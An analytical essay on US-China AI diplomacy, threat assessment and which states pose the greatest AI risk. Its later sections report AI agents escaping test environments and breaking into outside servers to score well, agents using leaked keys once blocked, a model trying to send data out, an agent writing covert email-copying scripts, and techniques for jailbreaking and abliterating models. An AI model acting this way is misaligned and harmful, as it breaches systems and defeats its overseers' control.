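The government that receives a warning must also decide whether to believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks an attack on a hospital is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and Washington then says it was an accident. If Washington would say so after 90% of accidents but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, Beijing should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If the message comes with technical logs that Washington could supply after 90% of accidents but convincingly fake after only 10% of deliberate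 attacks, the estimate should rise to 90%.

The logs that would make a warning believable could also reveal what the model can do and how the company guards it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The two sides could perhaps agree to share only a minimum, such as which systems the agent reached and how to recognise and block it, and leave out how it works. That would help the victim's engineers but would be weaker evidence than the logs that nobody had sent the agent on purpose.

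Sisson's second category of incident, deliberate attacks that use AI, is harder still, because a government that ordered an attack has little reason to report it. For attacks by criminals, though, a warning could show that the government was not behind them.

Much else is undecided. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Both sides also have to answer the channel in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two armed forces already had a telephone link.

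### Positions on slowing down

An incident channel does not limit what either side may build. Washington and Moscow made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear weapons accidents, and both kept enlarging their arsenals. The human-control statements go a little further by restricting how armed forces may use AI. A limit on capability would instead, for example, cap the computing power used in a training run or bar companies from automating the research that improves their models.

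Trump has mostly rejected such limits in order to preserve the American lead. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it.

His announcement of joint guardrails a day later seems to contradict this. He may object to rules that many countries write together but not to a deal with Xi. The guardrails could also consist only of the military understanding and the incident channel. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement did not affect the competition. So the announcement is weak evidence that the administration wants to slow down.

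Beijing talks more readily about common rules, but its calls for human control do not by themselves require slower progress. In Shenzhen, Xi and other Asian leaders said that countries should share AI fairly and regulate it, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). China's foreign ministry objects to Washington's attempt to slow Chinese companies. Two days before the summit, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

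The Los Angeles Times suggests that Beijing could enter talks with the strong argument that American companies are the ones pushing the world towards dangerous AI. China could then ask the United States to do most of the slowing down. Many Americans would see that as a way for China to catch up, just as many Chinese see American proposals as a way to keep China behind.

### Military AI in larger forums

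The United States has moved away from joint statements on military AI at multilateral meetings. Three summits on the responsible use of military AI asked governments to endorse non-binding documents. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has also voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

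| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Summit in A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

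Both resolutions passed easily, with 164 votes in 2023 and 156 in 2025, but neither is binding. A binding treaty could come from separate talks in Geneva, whose mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. Those talks require consensus, so the United States, China or Russia alone can block a rule that most countries want. China has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, including those that nobody can stop once they are launched, and few weapons in service would fit that description.

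The American vote in 2025 and Bessent's announcement a year later fit the view that this administration prefers bilateral deals. Russia is still not part of the US-China talks on AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, but they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### Did a wider lead or a shared scare bring them to the table?

Chris McGuire argues that a larger American lead makes agreement easier. If he is right, the talks should have advanced when the gap grew. The table lists the results of the talks alongside estimates of the gap made at the time.

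| Meeting | Result | Estimated Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Permission to start talks | Seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, range 4–14 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | Same |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to talk about AI safety | About eight months |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Four to six months, measured in July |
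| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unwritten understanding on military decisions, promise of guardrails | Six to seven months |

The estimates show no clear link between the size of the US lead and how much the two governments agree on. The governments agreed on more in September than in May, although the estimates suggest that China's lag had shrunk. But the May estimate comes from CAISI and the July one from a different source, Epoch AI's index, and such estimates can be wrong by several months. None of them includes Mythos Preview, which put the United States further ahead.

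Shared fear explains the timing better, mainly because Washington changed its mind after Mythos. Xi already seemed to want an emergency channel in 2023, when no American model looked like a weapon. Between May and September, AI agents also broke into several real organisations, which made the danger of accidents much easier to imagine.

The diplomatic calendar may explain part of the progress too. In May, Trump and Xi had already planned the September visit and agreed to support each other as hosts of the November and December summits. Leaders who meet four times a year need something to announce each time, and an incident channel is easy to agree on. Beijing also had reason to be accommodating in Shenzhen, since it hoped to prevent more chip restrictions.

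Six meetings are too few to separate these causes, especially since the same Chinese leader attended all the summits and each meeting prepared for the next. The only clear turning point is the spring of 2026, when Mythos both widened the American lead and frightened the two governments. A serious accident when Chinese models had nearly caught up would make the causes easier to separate. Under McGuire's theory, Beijing would still refuse real limits, whereas fear of another accident might lead both sides to accept them.

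## How are a rival's intentions weighed against its capabilities?

Washington and Beijing have promised each other little about AI, and neither can check most of what the other does. Each therefore has to judge how dangerous the other is from what it can do and what it seems to want. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer combined the two in a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

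According to Vandepeer's *Rethinking Threat* (2011), British and American intelligence services thought this way before Singer published the formula, and intelligence analysts still do.

### Threat as a product

A rival's threat can be scored by multiplying its capability, from 0 to 100, by its hostile intent, from 0 to 1. A fanatical group with an intent of 1 but no weapons scores 0. France's capability might be 80, since its nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but Americans put its intent to do so at zero, so it also scores 0. A moderately strong and moderately hostile state, at 50 and 0.5, scores 25.

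Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, a threat disappears if either does. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough points out in *The origin of threat assessment* that the Cold War threat ended instead because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, even though most of the missiles remained.

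If threat is measured as capability times intent, multiplying the average estimate of each gives the average threat only when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose an analyst thinks a secretive rival is equally likely to be weak and friendly (capability 10, intent 0.1) or strong and hostile (capability 90, intent 0.9). Multiplying the average capability of 50 by the average intent of 0.5 gives a threat of 25. But the threat is 1 in the first case and 81 in the second, so the average is 41.

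A rival's intentions and capabilities are often related. A state that wants to attack builds weapons, and a state that has weapons may start to want things it could not get before. A frightened state also builds weapons, which is how a security dilemma begins. Analysts also link the two when they use one to estimate the other. If they calculate threat as capability times intent and treat a growing arsenal as proof of hostile intent, doubling the arsenal doubles both factors and quadruples the estimated threat.

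Singer's formula also assumes that harm is deliberate. Vandepeer cites Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden, who object that states sometimes act by accident. Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so by the formula they posed no threat. This makes it a poor guide to the risk of losing control of AI, where a friendly but careless country can be as dangerous as a hostile one.

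### Can a state know what its rival wants?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, because no higher authority will protect a state that guesses wrong. In Singer's terms, where threat is capability multiplied by intent, this amounts to setting intent at 1, so threat equals capability.

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument to pairs of countries that supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States around 1900. Most of what a state can learn about a rival fits both good and bad intentions, and even a sincere leader cannot guarantee a successor's intentions. International Security's *Why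 the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* applies this argument to the present rivalry, in which both countries keep arming because neither can be confident that the other is peaceful.

Planners often defend a focus on capabilities by saying that intentions can change overnight while armies take years to build. This argument is weaker for AI, because a state can steal or download a model in a day and hackers can use it almost at once.

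Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory includes intent as one of four factors that make a state look threatening. As *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) summarises Walt's 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*, a state looks more threatening if it has greater total resources, is closer, has more offensive power and seems more aggressive. This explains why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 against the weaker Soviet Union. It also fits Japan and Taiwan today, which seek help from the country that leads in AI to protect themselves from China.

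AI changes some of these factors. Distance hardly matters for a cyberattack, though it still matters for an invasion of Taiwan. Offensive power is also harder to judge, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states have less to fear from each other when defence is easier than attack and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that only wants security can then show its intentions by buying the defensive kind. It has no obvious way to do this with AI, which is a problem for the more hopeful theories like this one.

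### Costly signals

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think states can still learn something about each other's motives from costly signals, which are acts that a state with different intentions would be unwilling to take. Such an act may use up resources that the state cannot recover or limit what it can do later. A promise of peace reveals little, since an aggressor can make it just as easily. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded directly to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, and the question remains open among specialists.

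An invented example shows how a signal can reveal a rival's intentions. A government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. Ninety-five per cent of each kind of state would say that they want peace, so hearing it doesn't change the government's estimate. But 60% of peaceful states would let inspectors into their main AI laboratories, and only 10% of aggressive ones would. If the rival lets them in, the chance that it is peaceful rises to 86% (0.6 / 0.7). If it refuses, the chance falls to 31% (0.4 / 1.3). Some chance remains because a peaceful state may also have secrets to protect.

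Whether an 86% chance that the rival is peaceful is enough to justify holding back depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose holding back against an aggressive rival would do 100 units of harm, while competing needlessly with a peaceful one would do 10. The government should then compete if it puts the chance of aggression above about 9% (10 / 110). It still puts that chance at 14%, so Rosato's conclusion follows even though the signal was informative. If needless competition would do 30 units of harm, the threshold rises to 23% (30 / 130) and the government should hold back.

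Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about how bad an unnecessary arms race would be. With most weapons such a race wastes money, but with AI it may also make a disaster more likely, which is a reason to act even when trust is incomplete.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

These theories describe what governments should notice about a rival. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines what the British government actually noticed about Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and what the American government noticed about the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. The book draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

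Political leaders judged a rival's intentions mainly by their prior beliefs and by vivid information, especially their impressions of its leaders. They paid surprisingly little attention to its weapons. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, gave him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although a build-up was under way and Brzezinski was the administration's leading hawk.

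The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was about as costly as a signal can be, yet President Carter's advisers disagreed about what it meant. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, already thought the Soviets were expansionist. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, called the invasion an aberration and still believed the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Carter changed his mind completely. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and felt they understood each other, so he took the invasion and Brezhnev's excuse for it partly as a personal betrayal.

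Rational people who start from different beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same event. If an expansionist state is three times as likely as an opportunistic one to invade, then an invasion should raise one observer's estimate that the state is expansionist from 50% to 75%, and a more doubtful observer's from 10% to 25%. Both observers should update, but Yarhi-Milo found that some officials, including Vance, did not. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, likewise dismissed Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions despite the sacrifices they required, whereas Reagan became convinced that Soviet aims had changed, partly through his meetings with Gorbachev.

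Personal impressions can also mislead. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, and his colleagues repeatedly used Hitler's private assurances as evidence of his plans.

Intelligence services relied on what they could count. American estimates in the late 1970s predicted that the Soviet Union would behave more aggressively as its military advantage grew. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were weaker also thought Soviet aims were more moderate. Some of the reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then inferred intentions from those estimates.

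Yarhi-Milo studied only how democracies assessed dictatorships, because dictatorships' archives are mostly closed, so her findings may not describe how Beijing assesses Washington. She also did not try to establish whose judgments were correct. The record of three well-known estimates illustrates how each method can fail.

### Three failures of estimation

The "missile gap" began with an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce. In August 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. They had little evidence that it was building that many. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to American fears by boasting that one factory had produced 250 rockets in a year.

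| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | From 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later historical accounts, for 1961 | About four |

Satellite photographs brought the figure down in 1961, and the United States turned out to be ahead. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. Analysts had treated the Soviet ability to build missiles as a plan to build them. The split in 1960 also suggests that institutional interests affected the estimates, since the Air Force gave the highest one and had the most to gain from more American bombers and missiles.

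Team B made the opposite mistake. By the mid-1970s critics complained, correctly, that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the previous decade. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts, known as Team B, review the same secret evidence that CIA analysts used. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, argued that the analysts counted weapons and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The panel started instead from the belief that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

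The panel then relied on that belief where it lacked evidence. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It also found no sign of an advanced Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that this absence might mean the Soviets had already deployed one. If an analyst treats missing evidence as evidence of concealment, no observation can count against the theory. Pipes had a fair point that weapons alone do not reveal a country's intentions, but the CIA later concluded that Soviet arms purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

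Inferring intentions from capabilities can also make a rival look safer than it is. Yarhi-Milo reports that in April 1938 the heads of the British armed forces estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They generally expected Hitler to wait until his forces were ready, but he invaded Poland in September 1939.

### What China wants from AI

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. The national "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government. Its 2025 plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no comparable target for model capability. Robots are another priority, and the Chinese company Unitree said it built more than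 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A country could become the most influential by getting its models and robots into factories everywhere, without building AGI first. The agencies' judgment may partly restate a public ambition, since China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

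Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called it his company's destination in 2024. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence. Chan acknowledges such statements but thinks they are not typical of the industry. Even if they are rare, they matter because a few companies build the strongest models, and Beijing could adopt the same goal if one of those companies came close to reaching it.

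Chan also attributes China's present priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, which makes those priorities weaker evidence of its intentions. A country that lacks the resources to race for AGI will concentrate on something else even if it would prefer to race, and it might change course if it had more chips.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence, because Beijing gave up a lot by keeping around 600,000 of these Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong. A government that thought AGI was two years away and meant to get there first would probably have let them in. Suppose such a government had a 15% chance of keeping the chips out, and one with a longer horizon had a 60% chance. An analyst who began at even odds should then lower the probability that Beijing is racing to AGI from 50% to 20% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.60)).

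The same act is not reassuring about the longer term. If China made all its own chips, others would find it much harder to put under pressure, and Chan compares its effort to do so to the Manhattan Project. He also says the Chinese military and security services have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. The evidence is therefore consistent with a government that wants wide economic use now and independence later, but it doesn't show what that government would do with a frontier model.

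### How the United States looks from Beijing

Chinese suspicion of American motives predates the chip controls. Yarhi-Milo cites Chinese officials who, around 2012, saw American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". A Chinese analyst who applied Singer's formula today would rate both American capability and hostile intent as high.

The United States clearly has the capability, with the best models and most of the world's AI compute. Official statements are evidence of its intent. In the July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Pete Hegseth's order for an "AI-first" military is further evidence.

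By the logic of costly signals, US export controls are more credible evidence of intent than talk is, because they are expensive. In 2025 Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after Washington restricted the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The controls are evidence that the United States will pay to keep China behind.

Export controls are poor evidence of why the United States wants to hold China back in AI. A government that wanted to dominate China would impose them, but so would one that feared Chinese attacks or wanted time to make AI safe. Using the lead to slow down AI development would help show which motive it had, but the Trump administration has rejected that. The administration did agree to sell China the H200 chip, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hold China back above all else. But the US government was to take a quarter of the revenue, so a suspicious Chinese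 official could explain the sale as business. American hawks can likewise explain Beijing's refusal to buy the chip as industrial policy. Yarhi-Milo found that hawks typically explain away reassuring acts like these.

Military plans are similarly ambiguous, because the American and Chinese armed forces would both want AI tools for defense as well as attack. American analysts worry when a Chinese army unit asks for AI that can find American ships, and Chinese analysts have as much reason to worry about Hegseth's project to turn intelligence into weapons within hours.

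### Acts that would reveal something

An act is informative only if a state seeking dominance would find it much more painful than a state seeking security.

| Act | What it would cost a state that wanted dominance | What weakens it as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Either government promises to keep humans in control | Almost nothing | Both kinds of state would do it |
| Washington accepts an inspected limit on the largest training runs | Its surest way of pulling further ahead | Beijing may suspect secret runs elsewhere |
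| Washington sells advanced chips in large numbers | Part of its lead, which it could not take back | The sales also earn money |
| Beijing lets inspectors into its large data centres | Secrecy about its chips and its weaknesses | It might do so mainly to get American limits in return |
| Beijing effectively stops its companies from distilling American models | A cheap way to stay close behind | Outsiders could not easily check it |
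| Either side keeps its best hacking model from its own armed forces | An immediate military advantage | Nobody outside could see it |

Signing the same agreement can reveal more about one country's intentions than about the other's. A limit on frontier training would hold back the United States more, so China's signature would reveal little about its motives. China would give up far more by accepting a freeze on computing power at present levels, which would lock in the American advantage.

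A company's pause reveals even less about its government. Washington did not order OpenAI's pause in September 2026, for example. A Chinese official would learn more if the American government announced a limit in advance, enforced it on a profitable model and let outsiders check compliance.

Even a well-chosen signal may fail if decision-makers do not notice it. Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that a signal is most likely to work when it is a visible, surprising concession from a leader the other leader has met. Trump and Xi met repeatedly in 2026, so their opinions of each other may influence them more than comparisons of chip numbers, though their intelligence services will probably keep counting chips.

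### Ambition and achievement

Qian argues that American fear of China rests on mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. The ambitions often come from Chinese central policy documents, which American readers treat as descriptions of what China can do.

The missile gap supports her argument. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles expressed ambition at best, but many Americans took them as fact. In Singer's formula, this mistake counts intent twice, once as intent and again as capability.

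The best argument for weighing a rival's intentions is that a government's preparations take time, so it has to plan for what the rival will have when they are complete. If a defence takes five years to build, China's plans for the next five years matter more than its current models. Waiting for proof that a rival has succeeded can also be dangerous, as the Americans found when the first Soviet atomic bomb came four years earlier than they expected. And China's plans have sometimes succeeded. Its government promoted electric cars for years before Chinese companies came to dominate the industry.

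The reply justifies taking Chinese plans seriously, but how seriously should also depend on how likely they are to succeed. Chan notes that in 2014 China set out to become a global leader in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. It has made progress, but he expects a Chinese version of the best lithography machines to be years from commercial use. An American official could reasonably prepare for China to make advanced chips in the 2030s while denying that it is about to overtake the United States.

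Overestimating a rival can have lasting effects even after the mistake is discovered. The Kennedy administration learned in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which had started the decade with a handful of intercontinental missiles, spent the rest of it catching up.

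## Which states pose the greatest risk?

The state most likely to lose control of an AI system may not be the one most likely to attack someone with it. Singer's threat formula scores accidents at zero, so ranking states separately for each risk is more useful.

### Loss of control

Losing control of AI requires a capable system and inadequate safeguards, but not hostile intent. The danger therefore arises first where the most capable systems are, which is currently at American companies.

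The clearest case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given its agents a set of hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents turned an internal software server into a message board, coordinated there and looked for ways out. About 700 agents took part, and they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, apparently to do well on the exercises. OpenAI says the main cause was a highly capable research model that it used only internally, with reduced safeguards. By late September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected their websites or security.

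Google, Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. In May, a Gemini model guessed passwords and got into three companies' systems. Claude models gained access to three organisations, and a Meta model exploited a software flaw and changed another company's internal systems. Faulty test set-ups had left these agents connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out. All three companies had worked with the same testing firm, Irregular, so the incidents are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than three independent failures would be.

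Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic had missed it because the AI agent it used to search its test transcripts overlooked some of them.

There is much less comparable reporting from China. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In October 2026, Tencent acknowledged that agents on its systems had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. This was apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company, according to the Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*.

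The Tencent agents were looking up which entrances people use at Chinese parks, museums and zoos. When Alibaba's map service blocked them, they tried other ways to get the information, including access keys they had found in public code. Most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed. Tencent said that it was using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and that its own models were not responsible, so the incident may be weak evidence about Chinese models in particular.

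China may have had fewer incidents, or its companies may disclose fewer of them. Tencent made its statement only after the outside research group Swarmchasers published its findings. But outsiders also found some of the websites that OpenAI's agents misused, so discovery by outsiders does not by itself show that Chinese companies are more secretive.

The country that faces the danger first may not be the one where a disaster is most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies reach a dangerous level of capability first and have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If they avoid one, Chinese companies reach the same level seven months later and, being less careful, have a 20% chance. The chance that the disaster starts in the United States is then 10%, and the chance that it starts in China is 18% (0.9 × 0.2). If Chinese companies are as careful as American ones, the Chinese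 figure falls to 9%. The ranking therefore depends on how careful Chinese companies are, which is hard to judge from so few reports.

### Misuse by others

A company can also create danger by making a powerful model available to people who intend harm. The risk depends on how capable the model is, how often it refuses dangerous requests and how easily a user can get round the refusals. The intentions of the company's government have little effect on this risk.

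CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and other models sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. Its safeguards worked better on hacking requests. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, and well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks.

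CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers include in the public versions, and tested GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own computer. This is a fair way to compare what a malicious user can get, but it probably exaggerates the difference in how the developers trained the models. CAISI did not test the version that Z.ai runs for its own customers. It also did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so a model that gave useless answers could look as dangerous as one that gave accurate ones.

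A model's refusals offer limited protection once its weights are public. A user can find the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights to suppress it, a method called abliteration. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report says that a user can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Those reports do not establish whether the attacker would have failed with another model.

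There is still a good case for open weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its work and keep using it if the developer raises prices or withdraws the service. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. He finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system and that companies should take precautions whatever the model's origin. DoorDash, for example, treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

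Open weights also let outsiders look for problems. The Canadian company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen model had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing, but that Cohere's test environment had blocked it. Cohere published its records and a script so that others could check the finding, according to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but there could still be up to 100 a week on a service handling ten million actions in that time. Some researchers suspected the behavior was left over from training rather than espionage, and Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it could not tell.

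Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a company can repair or withdraw a closed one. China is the main source of this risk for now because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The risk comes from publication, so it would be much the same if an American company released an equally capable model.

### State hacking

Hacking by governments does require intent, and China is the government most often linked to it in the public record. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025), they told the model that it was helping a cybersecurity employee run tests, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that 80–90% of the operation ran without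 direct human control, but only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* quotes experts who saw the attack as a sign of future threats, but also quotes Michal Wozniak, who dismissed it as advanced automation.

Groups linked to three other governments have used AI as well:

- **Russia:** In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber emergency team described malware that asked Alibaba's Qwen model to write its commands. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence.
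- **North Korea:** Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, which earned money for their government.
- **Iran:** Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the government-backed hackers it had identified. They used it to research defence organisations and write deceptive messages, among other things.

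The Chinese and North Korean operations used an American model, and the Russian one used a Chinese model, so none of these groups needed a good model from its own country. Knowing which country leads in models therefore does little to predict who will use AI for hacking, unless the leader can keep others from using its systems.

Much less is public about Western governments. The United States has long carried out cyberattacks, and Stuxnet is widely attributed to it and Israel. Forbes reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that develops AI for offensive operations. The contract is evidence of interest in such AI, but not of what American hackers have done with it. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

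Most public attributions of hacking come from American companies and allied governments, which makes the record lopsided. Anthropic and Google can see how people use their services, and they have reason to expose hostile foreign hackers but little reason to expose an American agency, which may be a customer. They also cannot see how people use open-weight models on private computers. The evidence that Chinese groups use AI for hacking is strong, but it cannot show that they do so more than American groups.

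### Military escalation

AI could help turn a crisis into a war if it misread a radar signal, gave commanders bad advice or left them too little time to think. The states that pose the greatest risk of this kind are those that can do the most damage, whatever the quality of their AI models. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia have nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. Fear of being attacked first could lead either of them to start a war it did not want.

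Weaker states may accept less reliable systems. In a 2019 paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that states have more reason to automate their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces would survive an attack.

Suppose, for example, that a government thinks it faces a 1% chance of a surprise attack each year and expects automatic retaliation to cut that by half a percentage point. If it regards an accidental launch as no worse than a surprise attack, it would accept a system with a 0.2% chance of launching by mistake each year. A government with well-hidden submarines might put the chance of a surprise attack at only 0.02%. Automatic retaliation could reduce that by at most 0.02 points, so this government should reject the same system.

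There is some evidence that states automate parts of their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Russia is now developing Poseidon, an underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the country's command system, though officers could carry this out under standing orders, without AI.

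The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China agreed to a similar statement with the United States in 2024. Russia has joined neither statement, which is a reason to worry more about Russia. But these are only promises, and a crisis over Taiwan would involve the United States and China, which have both made them.

### Repression and concentrated power

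A government can watch its own people with older image recognition, without a frontier model, if it also has cameras, data and police who will act on the results. China is the best-documented case. Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, phones and cameras and to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it flagged lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in the region might amount to crimes against humanity.

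There is also evidence that the technology works as intended. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared protests across China with local purchases of facial recognition. Officials bought more facial recognition after unrest. Where they had more of it, good weather and other conditions that usually encourage protest led to fewer protests than they did elsewhere. Chinese companies also sell surveillance equipment abroad, so other governments can copy the method.

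The case for worrying about the United States is mostly about what it could do with far better AI than anyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. A leader could gain control through AI that obeyed only them, loyalties hidden in AI systems during training, or sole access to the best models. The argument applies to any country, but the one with the strongest AI would face the danger first.

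American courts, elections and newspapers are real safeguards, stronger than any equivalents in China, but they protect Americans better than foreigners. A country that could disarm its rivals would face few outside limits, even if it remained a democracy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that American officials may object when a company tries to set such limits itself. Still, the argument about American dominance is largely a forecast, while the evidence against China concerns things its government has already done.

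### Safety practice and law

American companies disclose more about their safety failures than Chinese ones do. In September 2026, OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework, covering six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In November it reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. But OpenAI designed the framework itself, so it can choose what to leave out.

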